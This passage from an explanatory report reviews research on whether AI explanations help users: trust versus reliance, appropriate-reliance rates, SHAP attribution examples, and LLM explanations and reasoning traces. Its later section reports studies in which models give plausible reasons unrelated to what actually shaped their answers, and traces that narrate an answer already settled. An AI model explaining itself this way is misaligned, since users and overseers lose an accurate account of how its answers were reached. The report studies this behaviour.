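The test would still be useful for users. The idle-session bug was material to any programmer about to leave a session idle. The carbon emissions from training were not, though they may be material to a government planning its energy supply. But a company that picks its audience could pick an undemanding one, writing for investors and customers and deciding that people turned down by its hiring software are not among its main readers. A common list of questions such as the index's offers some protection, because a company can't drop a question just because the people who want the answer aren't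 its customers.

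## How to test whether information helps the people who receive it

A company that has chosen its readers still has to find out whether its information helps them. Take a hospital that adds a short explanation to every prediction from a tool for spotting patients at risk. It could look for an improvement in any of five things:

- Liking: do nurses prefer the tool with the explanation?
- Stated trust: do they say that they trust it?
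- Comprehension: can they correctly answer questions about it, such as which patients it tends to get wrong?
- Reliance: do they follow its advice, and in which cases?
- Decision quality: do the right patients get extra care?

Information that improves one measure of helpfulness can worsen another. A well-written explanation may please nurses and win their trust without helping them spot the AI tool's mistakes. Samu's review of research on AI advice, *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (2026), calls this a "fluency trap". In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) warn that an explanation can persuade people that they understand a model when they don't, so a quiz is a better test of comprehension than asking them whether they understand. Even a nurse who passes the quiz may not have time to double-check the patients the tool gets wrong.

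### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people can have either without the other. A nurse may follow a tool they distrust because they have only four minutes per patient, or overrule a tool they trust because they know the patient well.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's answers to a trust questionnaire with what they did. The correlation between stated trust and following the AI's advice was 0.43, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less trust. One said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A company that aimed for high trust scores would treat this person's low trust as a failure, even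 though it led them to check the AI's claims.

Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. About half also saw which words had influenced the AI. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without this explanation and 4.40 with it. But when people first answered wrongly and then received correct advice, they switched to it 39% of the time with the explanation and 30% without it. The difference was only just statistically significant, but a trust questionnaire would not have detected it.

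People can trust a system as much as its average accuracy warrants and still make poor decisions. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. Someone who knows this but can't tell good advice from bad might follow a random 70% of it. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that this person would be right only 58% of the time: 49% from following correct advice and 9% from rejecting wrong advice. Following all the advice would have given 70%. Someone who could always tell which advice was wrong would also follow 70% of it, but would be right every time.

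### Two rates of appropriate reliance

To measure whether people can tell good advice from bad, Schemmer and colleagues have them answer each question alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. Two rates summarise the results:

- The switching rate, which Schemmer and colleagues call *relative AI reliance*, covers cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
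- The holding-firm rate, or *relative self-reliance*, covers cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

Ideally both would be 100%, but Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve this, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to recognise.

Suppose a nurse decides whether each of 100 patients is at high risk, first alone and then with the tool's advice. The hospital later repeats this with a persuasive explanation added. The last two columns show the number of correct final decisions.

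| Before the nurse sees the advice | Decisions | Right in the end, advice only | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse and AI both right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Nurse and AI both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Only the nurse right | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 71 |

The nurse alone would get 60 right and the AI alone 70. With advice only, the nurse has a switching rate of 24 out of 30, or 80%, and a holding-firm rate of 8 out of 20, or 40%. Together they get 72 right, more than either would alone.

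The explanation raises the switching rate to 90% and halves the holding-firm rate to 20%. The nurse now corrects three more mistakes but abandons four more right answers, so the number of correct final decisions falls to 71. But the nurse's final decision matches the AI's for 93 patients instead of 86, and the nurse may well report more trust in the tool. A hospital that measured only trust or agreement would conclude that the explanation had worked.

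Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. To beat the AI, the nurse has to reject bad advice more often than good advice. The nurse rejects bad advice 8 times and good advice 6 times with advice only, and 4 times and 3 times with the explanation. To beat their own unaided score, the nurse has to switch to right answers more often than to wrong ones, which they do easily in both cases. Both versions of the tool therefore pass, although one is worse, which is a good reason to report the rates as well as whether the tool passes.

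Studies also need to report the number of cases behind each rate. Suppose the AI alone had been right about 40 patients and the nurse alone about 10. The same change in the two rates would then have corrected four more mistakes and caused two, for a net gain of two. Neither the rates nor the total reflects how serious each mistake is, and missing a patient who is about to have a heart attack is far worse than making an unnecessary phone call.

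Studies have found this kind of trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher switching rate than explanations based on features alone, but to a lower holding-firm rate than no explanation. In *To rely or not to rely?* (2025), 400 participants answered logic and estimation questions with advice from a language model. The three interventions tested reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which can happen if people become warier of all advice, good or bad.

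A single combined score may not show whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect, because if most advice is correct, they can improve their score just by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the researchers caution that this isn't evidence that people distinguished correct advice from incorrect.

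Asking people for a first answer changes the task. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, which Schemmer and colleagues suspect kept the switching rate low in their experiment. Thinking about the question first can also reduce overreliance. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real tools give their advice straight away. A hospital could avoid these problems by giving all its nurses the advice during normal work, giving a random half the explanation as well, and comparing the two groups' final decisions. It would learn whether the explanation helped, though not who had changed their mind.

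### Three levels of evaluation

Real nurses are busy and patients' records are private, so researchers often test something simpler. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation, from the most realistic to the cheapest:

- In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do real tasks, or slightly shortened versions of them. Doctors make diagnoses with the system, and researchers check whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones from a human.
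- In *human-grounded* evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict what the model will output.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate something that they expect to make a model easier to understand, such as how few factors it uses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think tests without people are most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people have already shown to be understandable. They also accept such tests when a method isn't ready for users or when an experiment with people would be unethical. Much of the work on documentation still relies on tests without people, including Toma and colleagues' checks of machine-written model cards.

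Liao and Xiao argue that researchers should develop cheap tests "from the downstream up", starting with real use. Their example is a model that summarises old emails and chats to help someone write the next message. A study of people doing this might find that they need a summary to cover the important points, be easy to understand and help them decide what to write. Researchers could then describe the situation to paid raters, ask them to score summaries on those three qualities, and check the ratings against the results from real use. They would design an automatic score last and check it against the ratings.

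Without these checks, nobody knows whether a summary with a high score would help anyone write an email. Liao and Xiao say researchers should also validate simulated users, including those played by language models, with data from real people. They accept tests that need few resources for early academic work on a new algorithm, but consider it irresponsible for an organisation to release a system widely based only on such tests.

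Some questions call for tests that don't involve people. An explanation could improve nurses' decisions and still misrepresent how the model reached its prediction, and the nurses would have no way to notice. Sokol and Vogt therefore want researchers to test the method that generates an explanation separately from the way a product presents it. They propose mostly technical checks for the method and user studies for the presentation.

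### When a simplified task gives a different answer

Asking people to predict a model's output is a popular *proxy task*, a stand-in for the decision the system is supposed to help with. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether this task gives the same results as having people make the actual decision.

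The study used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgement with four similar meals for half of the photographs and with a list of the ingredients it had recognised for the other half. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation and predicted what the AI would decide. In the actual task, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and decided for themselves whether the meal reached the fat threshold.

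| | Proxy task: predict the AI | Actual task: judge the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI more with similar meals | 58% | 35% |
| Preferred the AI with similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A team that ran only the proxy task would have concluded that people prefer similar meals and do equally well with either explanation. In the actual task, most people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they caught the AI's errors much more often with similar meals. A team that chose by preference in the actual task would therefore have picked the explanation that was worse for catching errors. Preferences in the proxy task did favour the better explanation, but the actual task shows that preferences are a poor guide.

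The overall effect on decisions was small, and the two explanations did not differ significantly across all the photographs. When the AI was right, people scored 78% with the explanation based on similar meals and 81% with the one based on ingredients, a difference that could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues think this is due to mental effort. People can't predict the AI's decision without studying its explanation, but they can judge a meal by glancing at the recommendation and accepting it. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people doing the actual task may have skipped checking them.

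A third study suggests that watching people closely can also change the result. Eleven people did the actual task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. With so few people, mostly graduate students, the difference could have other causes. Still, the result is a reason for caution about studies like the one by Crisan and colleagues, who had people think aloud while reading model cards. Thinking aloud is a good way to find out what confuses readers, but it is less useful for predicting what they will do on their own.

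Buçinca and colleagues repeated both main experiments and got the same main results. But they tested only two kinds of explanation, and even in their actual task, paid participants judged photographs of food they would not eat. The results don't prove that proxy tasks always mislead, but they do mean that anyone who uses one should first show that it predicts what happens in the real task, as Liao and Xiao ask.

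### What researchers measure now

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, ten the switching rate and nine the holding-firm rate. Thirteen reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, so researchers paid more attention to people following bad advice than to people ignoring good advice. The review excluded studies with no objective measure of appropriate reliance, so measurement across all research on AI advice is probably weaker than these figures suggest.

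Researchers also use the word "overreliance" for different calculations. In the example above, the nurse who received only advice gave up a right answer for a wrong one 12 times. That is 60% of the 20 cases in which only the nurse was right at first. The formula for overreliance that Raees and Papangelis give divides the 12 by all 50 disagreements, which gives 24%. Researchers who didn't collect first answers would count how often the nurse ended up with the AI's wrong answer, which is 22 out of 30 cases, or 73%. Anyone comparing two studies needs to check the formula before concluding that one system misleads people more than another.

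Twenty of the 22 studies had people answer first, and 20 recruited crowd workers or other non-experts. About a third simulated the AI. These choices make experiments affordable but leave it uncertain whether a nurse would behave the same way with a real patient and a tool they had used for months. Most of the experiments measured one-off encounters, although people's reliance on a system can change as they see it succeed and fail.

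The measures work best when a question has one right answer and a person can either accept or reject the advice. A chatbot's summary of a lease may get the rent right, get the notice period wrong and leave out repairs, and the tenant may follow only parts of it. To calculate the two rates, a researcher would have to break the summary into separate decisions, such as when to give notice, and know the right answer to each. Raees and Papangelis describe suitable measures for generative AI as highly underexplored.

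## Why explanations of a model's predictions often fail users

Many experiments on AI advice test explanations that point to the inputs behind a prediction, such as the words in a hotel review. This is *feature attribution*, which assigns each input a share of the credit or blame for one output. LIME and SHAP are both methods for doing this, and the hospital team used feature attribution for its chart of risk factors. Engineers find it useful for spotting faults in a model, but it has helped users much less, partly because of how the methods work and partly because of how people read the results.

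### How attribution divides up a score

Suppose a bank gives loan applicants 0.4 points for every $1,000 of income and 2 points for every year in their job, and subtracts 0.8 points for every $1,000 of debt. It approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with an income of $45,000, three years in the job and debts of $20,000 scores 18 + 6 − 16 = 8, so the bank refuses the loan.

To explain the 8, an attribution method needs something to compare it with, such as the average applicant:

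| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $45,000 | $50,000 | −2 |
| Debt | $20,000 | $10,000 | −8 |
| Years in the job | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Score | 8 | 20 | −12 |

Debt accounts for two-thirds of the 12-point difference. The calculation is easy because each input adds or removes points regardless of the others, but most AI models combine their inputs in more complicated ways.

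Suppose the bank also takes 6 points off anyone who owes more than $15,000 and has spent less than four years in their job. The applicant's score drops to 2. Neither the debt nor the short time in the job would have triggered the penalty alone, so it isn't obvious which of them to attribute it to.

SHAP resolves this with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. It starts with the average applicant and swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each swap changes the score. The penalty is counted toward either debt or years, whichever is swapped in second. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders, so debt and years each get half the penalty. Debt's share becomes −11, years' becomes −5, and income's stays at −2. These add up to −18, the difference between 20 and 2.

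Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the general formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and s is the number of inputs in S. The score f(S) uses the applicant's own values for the inputs in S and average values for the rest, so the second bracket is the effect of adding input i to S. The fraction is the proportion of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

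For a single prediction, there are 8 combinations of inputs to score if the model has three inputs, and over a billion if it has 30. A shortcut gives exact values for models built from decision trees, but for most other complex models, including neural networks, SHAP has to estimate the shares, for example from a sample of combinations. Instead of using the formula, LIME makes small changes to the inputs, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simpler model to the results.

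### When the explanation misdescribes the model

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, point out that methods like LIME and SHAP only approximate a model's reasoning. Their explanations can therefore be wrong, and some researchers worry that users have to judge both the prediction and the explanation. Different methods also often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* notes, and a user who sees only one explanation would not know that others conflict with it.

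The stand-in values can also cause problems. When a method combines one applicant's age with other people's years in a job, the model may have to score a 20-year-old who has worked at the same company for 30 years. These scores affect the shares, even though no such person will ever apply.

Even exact shares depend on what the applicant is compared with. Under the bank's original rules, an approved applicant who earns $60,000, owes $20,000 and has been in the job for five years scores 18, which is 10 points more than our applicant. In this comparison, income gets −6, years in the job −4 and debt 0. Both charts are correct, but debt is the main reason for the refusal in one and doesn't matter at all in the other. A chart that leaves out the comparison is therefore hard to interpret, even for an expert.

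Whether inaccurate explanations lead to worse decisions is less clear. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people decided no better with models simple enough to read directly than with after-the-fact explanations of opaque ones. They conclude that how accurately an explanation describes the model is largely irrelevant when someone only has to accept or reject a prediction. This doesn't apply to a person refused a loan, who might act on an inaccurate explanation and spend months paying off a debt that had little to do with the refusal.

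### When the explanation answers a different question

The refused applicant probably wants to know what to do next. Judging by the table, the obvious answer is to pay off the extra $10,000 of debt, because debt has by far the largest share. But the applicant needs only two more points. Repaying $2,500 would be enough, and so would earning $5,000 more or staying in the job for another year. Income and years have the smallest shares, yet either could reverse the decision. Shares measure the distance from the average applicant, who is far above the cut-off, and this applicant only has to reach it. (Counterfactual explanations, which give a change that would reverse the decision, come closer to answering this question.)

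The loan officer instead wants to know whether the model is right about this applicant. The chart can't settle that either. It explains the score of 8, but someone who scores 8 may still be able to repay a loan. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* draws the same distinction between information about how a system reached its advice and evidence about the case itself.

An engineer who finds that a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's postcode, can use the attribution chart to start fixing the model. But as the hospital team found, people may ask "why" for different purposes, and attribution suits the engineer's purpose better than the applicant's.

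### Reading an explanation as a sign of quality

People can also gain confidence from an explanation they don't understand. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students taking a university AI course with 83 people who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves, but they explained them differently:

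- One gave reasons in ordinary language.
- One only announced its moves, for example that it would go right.
- One displayed the numbers it used to choose a move, without labels.

The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was. They couldn't show why one move was better than another, and participants didn't know what the numbers were or which move each one belonged to.

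Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. Both groups trusted the numbers too much. The AI students found the numerical robot harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but they thought it was more intelligent. They assumed that numbers were a sign of a logical method, and many expected that they could use them to repair the robot if it failed. A few did guess roughly what the numbers were.

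People without AI training preferred the announcements to the numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. Some took their own confusion as evidence that the robot was intelligent. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". They also used the announcements to check that the robot did what it had said it would do, a use the researchers hadn't intended.

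The robot that gave reasons came first overall. It chose its moves using the numbers, but its reasons came from a program that produces what a person making the same move might plausibly say while thinking aloud. Although the students had covered the robot's method of learning in their course, they could not tell from the videos that its spoken reasons played no part in its choices.

The study measured impressions of fictional robots, and real attribution charts have labels, so its results may not apply directly to them. The difference in how people read explanations is still a problem for companies that test explanations on their own staff, because an engineer may see something to debug in a chart that leads a customer to conclude the system must be clever.

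Experience with the right tools doesn't necessarily keep people from misreading explanations. In a 2020 study, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197. The data scientists trusted tools such as SHAP too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

One response is to explain the chart in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven explanation charts on subjects such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart once on its own and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol that explained how to read it and what it meant in this case. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

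Truss and colleagues didn't test whether anyone had understood the charts correctly or whether the predictions deserved more trust. Some of the texts may also have advertised the system. The researchers had told the model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and the text about circuit boards ended with a statement that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. People who saw only the chart didn't get this information, which is a good reason to trust the system more but has nothing to do with understanding the chart.

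Lukassen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a text's content from the effect of having a text at all. Their model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and language models turned its SHAP values into short summaries. Judges then estimated how far off each prediction was. All the judges saw the SHAP values, but some also got the right summary, some got one written for a different week, and some got no summary.

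| | Correct estimates | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Summary of this prediction | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Summary of a different prediction | 45.8% | 3.90 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content, but both increases in confidence were small, and the one from the mismatched summaries narrowly missed statistical significance.

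More importantly, the judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that had written the summaries, rather than people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would sway people even more easily, but only an experiment with people can show that.

### Following the AI more without catching its errors

In older experiments, explanations often changed how much people followed an AI without making them better at judging it. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested this by having people judge the mood of written reviews and solve logic problems. People and the AI were about equally good at these tasks, so following the AI more often would not alone have improved the results. Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but they did just as well without explanations, when they saw only the AI's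 answer and its confidence.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model worked were sometimes less likely to notice its large errors. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, this was because they concentrated on the model's reasoning and paid less attention to the apartment.

AI systems can now explain their own predictions in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a chart. Three experiments from 2026 tested whether these explanations lead to better decisions.

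*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) describes a study in which 320 people each made 20 predictions. Half predicted whether a student would pass a course, and the other half whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw explanations in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

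The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they did affect how often people followed the AI. Only the neutral style clearly increased agreement, and the effect tapered off when the language became extreme. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lead to more agreement. Perhaps people noticed when an explanation was pushing too hard to persuade them. They also took much longer to decide when they read the most extreme versions.

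A further exploratory analysis helps explain why more agreement brought no improvement. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, agreement with wrong predictions in some cases rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. This fits what Bansal and colleagues had found. Builders can't assume that even plain, neutral explanations are harmless.

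The best result for explanations came in November, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The researchers asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether 16 cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Participants saw photographs, technical details, the asking price and an AI's verdict, and half also saw the AI's written reasons. Three car experts had set the correct answers in advance, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI judged 75% of them correctly.

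| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Right overall | 62.4% | 65.4% |

The 3-point gain in appropriate reliance combines the 2.1-point gain among people who saw only the AI's overall verdict with the 3.8-point gain among those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details. The study counts any correct final decision as appropriate reliance. The overall effect was only just statistically significant.

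The whole gain came from people following good advice more often. They didn't get better at catching mistakes, and both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have been right 75% of the time. The reasons led people to rely more on a source that was more accurate than they were. That helps someone buying a car, but only if the AI's judgement is better than the buyer's. Showing people the AI's success rate might have helped as much, although the experiment didn't test this.

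The separate verdicts were riskier. With them, people followed good advice more often (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but overruled bad advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). If the AI had been right about only half of the cars, the same changes would have slightly lowered the share of correct decisions. The effect came entirely from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had made sure that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

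More worryingly, Lukassen and colleagues found that AI judges were worse at spotting unreliable predictions when given a written summary. The researchers replaced the household's past electricity use with figures that were wrong for the season, and the model made predictions from them. Its SHAP values correctly showed how it had used the false figures. The judges spotted 30% of the unreliable predictions without a summary and only 15% with one.

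Part of this was a general tendency to say "reliable". The summaries also made the judges slightly better at recognising sound predictions, from 95.0% to 98.3%. But the result suggests that an accurate explanation can do harm by describing in a neutral tone how a model used absurd inputs, which makes them look normal. A hospital or a bank would need a separate check for unusual data, because the explanation may not reveal it. Nobody yet knows whether people would be misled as much as these judges were.

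### Making an answer cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that people often fail to benefit from explanations because they weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain, rather than because they are lazy or gullible. They can accept the AI's answer, which takes no effort, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. If checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, the explanation saves them little effort, and many will accept the answer unchecked.

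This fits the experiment with photographs of meals, in which people may not have checked the ingredient lists. Explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on 731 people in five studies, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

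In small and medium-sized mazes, the path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and found the right exit more often. Other people got the same path as written directions, which they had to match to the maze step by step. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation.

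People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In another version, the path turned blue after going through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. With so few people, the true rate is probably above zero, but the result shows how much making errors obvious helps people reject wrong suggestions.

These results are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, but they also show how unusual the right conditions are. The path fully proved whether the exit was right or wrong. An attribution chart for a wrong prediction looks much like one for a right prediction, with nothing like a wall across the path to reveal the error.

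Companies could instead make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, for example by making people wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which this approach reduced overreliance. But people also rejected more good advice, and did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare such verification to checking the solution to a puzzle, which can be quick even when solving the puzzle takes a long time. A highlighted path through a maze is easy to check in this way, and so is an answer to a factual question when it comes with a sentence from a trusted source that contains it.

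They tested the rule against 29 published results. In all five cases where the explanation made the answer checkable, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, including both of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, they did better, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation.

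This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations made an answer checkable, and did so only after the results were published. The five successes also involved mazes or questions with known answers, so the kind of task may explain part of the difference. The rule covers only decisions about individual cases, so attribution may still help an auditor or an engineer looking for faults in a model.

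Fok and Weld accept that for many decisions, no explanation can meet their condition. Nobody can check today whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay. An explanation can at most help a loan officer check part of the decision.

The bank's inputs are one such part. An officer has little reason to doubt that the applicant owes $20,000, but the applicant may know that they paid off half of it last month. With the correct figure, the score would be 16 and the bank would approve the loan. The chart helps with this mistake only if the applicant can see both it and the figures the bank used.

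## What reasoning traces, written explanations and sources do for chatbot users

Chatbots give their reasons in sentences rather than charts, and many add links. Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot their lease and asks how much notice they need to give before moving out. The answer is two months, and it may come with any of four kinds of support:

- A *reasoning trace* is the text that a model writes before its answer. Here it might go through the lease clause by clause, with false starts and corrections.
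- A summary condenses the trace to a few sentences. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the full trace.
- An explanation written afterwards starts from the finished answer and gives reasons for it. The tenant can get one by asking, "Why two months?"
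- A source exists independently of the model, like the clause itself or a government page about tenancies.

A model writes traces and explanations as it writes any other text, by estimating what comes next. It then works out its answer from text that includes the trace, so the trace can affect the answer. But the calculations behind each word take place in the model's internal numbers, and the trace won't necessarily include everything that influenced them. An explanation written after the answer is even less closely connected to how the model reached it. The model estimates what a good case for "two months" would look like, and it could do this just as easily if the answer had come from somewhere else.

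Links can mislead in a similar way. Some chatbots search first and use the pages they find to write the answer, but software can also look for matching pages after the answer is written. Those pages may support the answer even though the chatbot didn't use them to write it.

### Whether a trace describes how the model got its answer

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace *faithful* when it reflects the information the model relied on. It describes a test in which researchers change the trace and see whether the answer changes with it. Another test is to put a hint in the question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Earlier studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that models frequently don't mention the hint.

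Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, ran the first kind of test on three open models. They asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that included an expected name (here Einstein) more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a reason for leaving the name out into the trace, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were absurd, such as hating humans, and others were fairly plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name. With these insertions, the expected name appeared on only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the reason, so the traces clearly affected the answers.

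The researchers then asked each model why the name was missing. DeepSeek-R1's replies gave the inserted reason 5% of the time when it was absurd and 35% when it was plausible. The figures were 18% and 71% for Qwen3-235B, and 1% and 14% for Qwen3-8B. Most of the other replies gave a respectable but unrelated reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. These rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers seem to have counted cases where the name had stayed on the list. Even so, a tenant who asks "Why two months?" could easily get a sensible reason that had no influence on the answer.

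Traces can also continue after the model has settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine fairly small open models and found that their internal state often indicated the final answer before the trace appeared to reach it. The rest of the trace was then closer to narration than to reasoning. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when a model cannot do the task well without the reasoning. A trace for a hard problem may therefore be more informative than one for an easy problem.

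Readers have trouble interpreting a trace even when it affects the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people to identify which step in a trace had influenced a later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

Like the loan officer assessing an applicant, the tenant mostly needs to know whether the answer is right, and faithfulness doesn't establish that. A trace can faithfully show how the chatbot misread the lease, and an explanation may still quote the right clause even if it doesn't reflect the chatbot's reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) makes a related distinction between getting the right answer and giving a valid derivation of it.

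### Judging answers that people can't work out themselves

Palod and colleagues tested whether traces and explanations help people catch errors when they can't solve the problem on their own. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each of them eight hard problems in maths, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they judged correctly whether an answer was right. Each of the five groups, with 25 people in each, saw something different beside the answers:

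| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. The table supports this for one-sided arguments but not for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The researchers also calculated that 47% of the answers people accepted were wrong when they saw no explanation, compared with 41% to 44% for each type of explanation. By this measure too, any explanation did slightly better than none.

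The two-sided arguments had the best result on wrong answers, perhaps because they gave people specific objections to consider. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the margin of error is around 10 points or more, and the fall from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance. Two-sided arguments are promising but need a larger trial.

In 83% of cases, participants said that the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 57% for the full trace. Yet the trace at least came from the model that produced the answer, whereas a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument after the answer was finished.

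An unhelpful trace may have been useful as a warning. When people found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly, because most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. If muddled traces tend to accompany wrong answers, a company that tidies them up for users may be removing a useful clue.

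### Errors that readers notice and errors they miss

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable, along with the reasoning for it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail that wasn't in the picture or caption.

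| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 3.23 |
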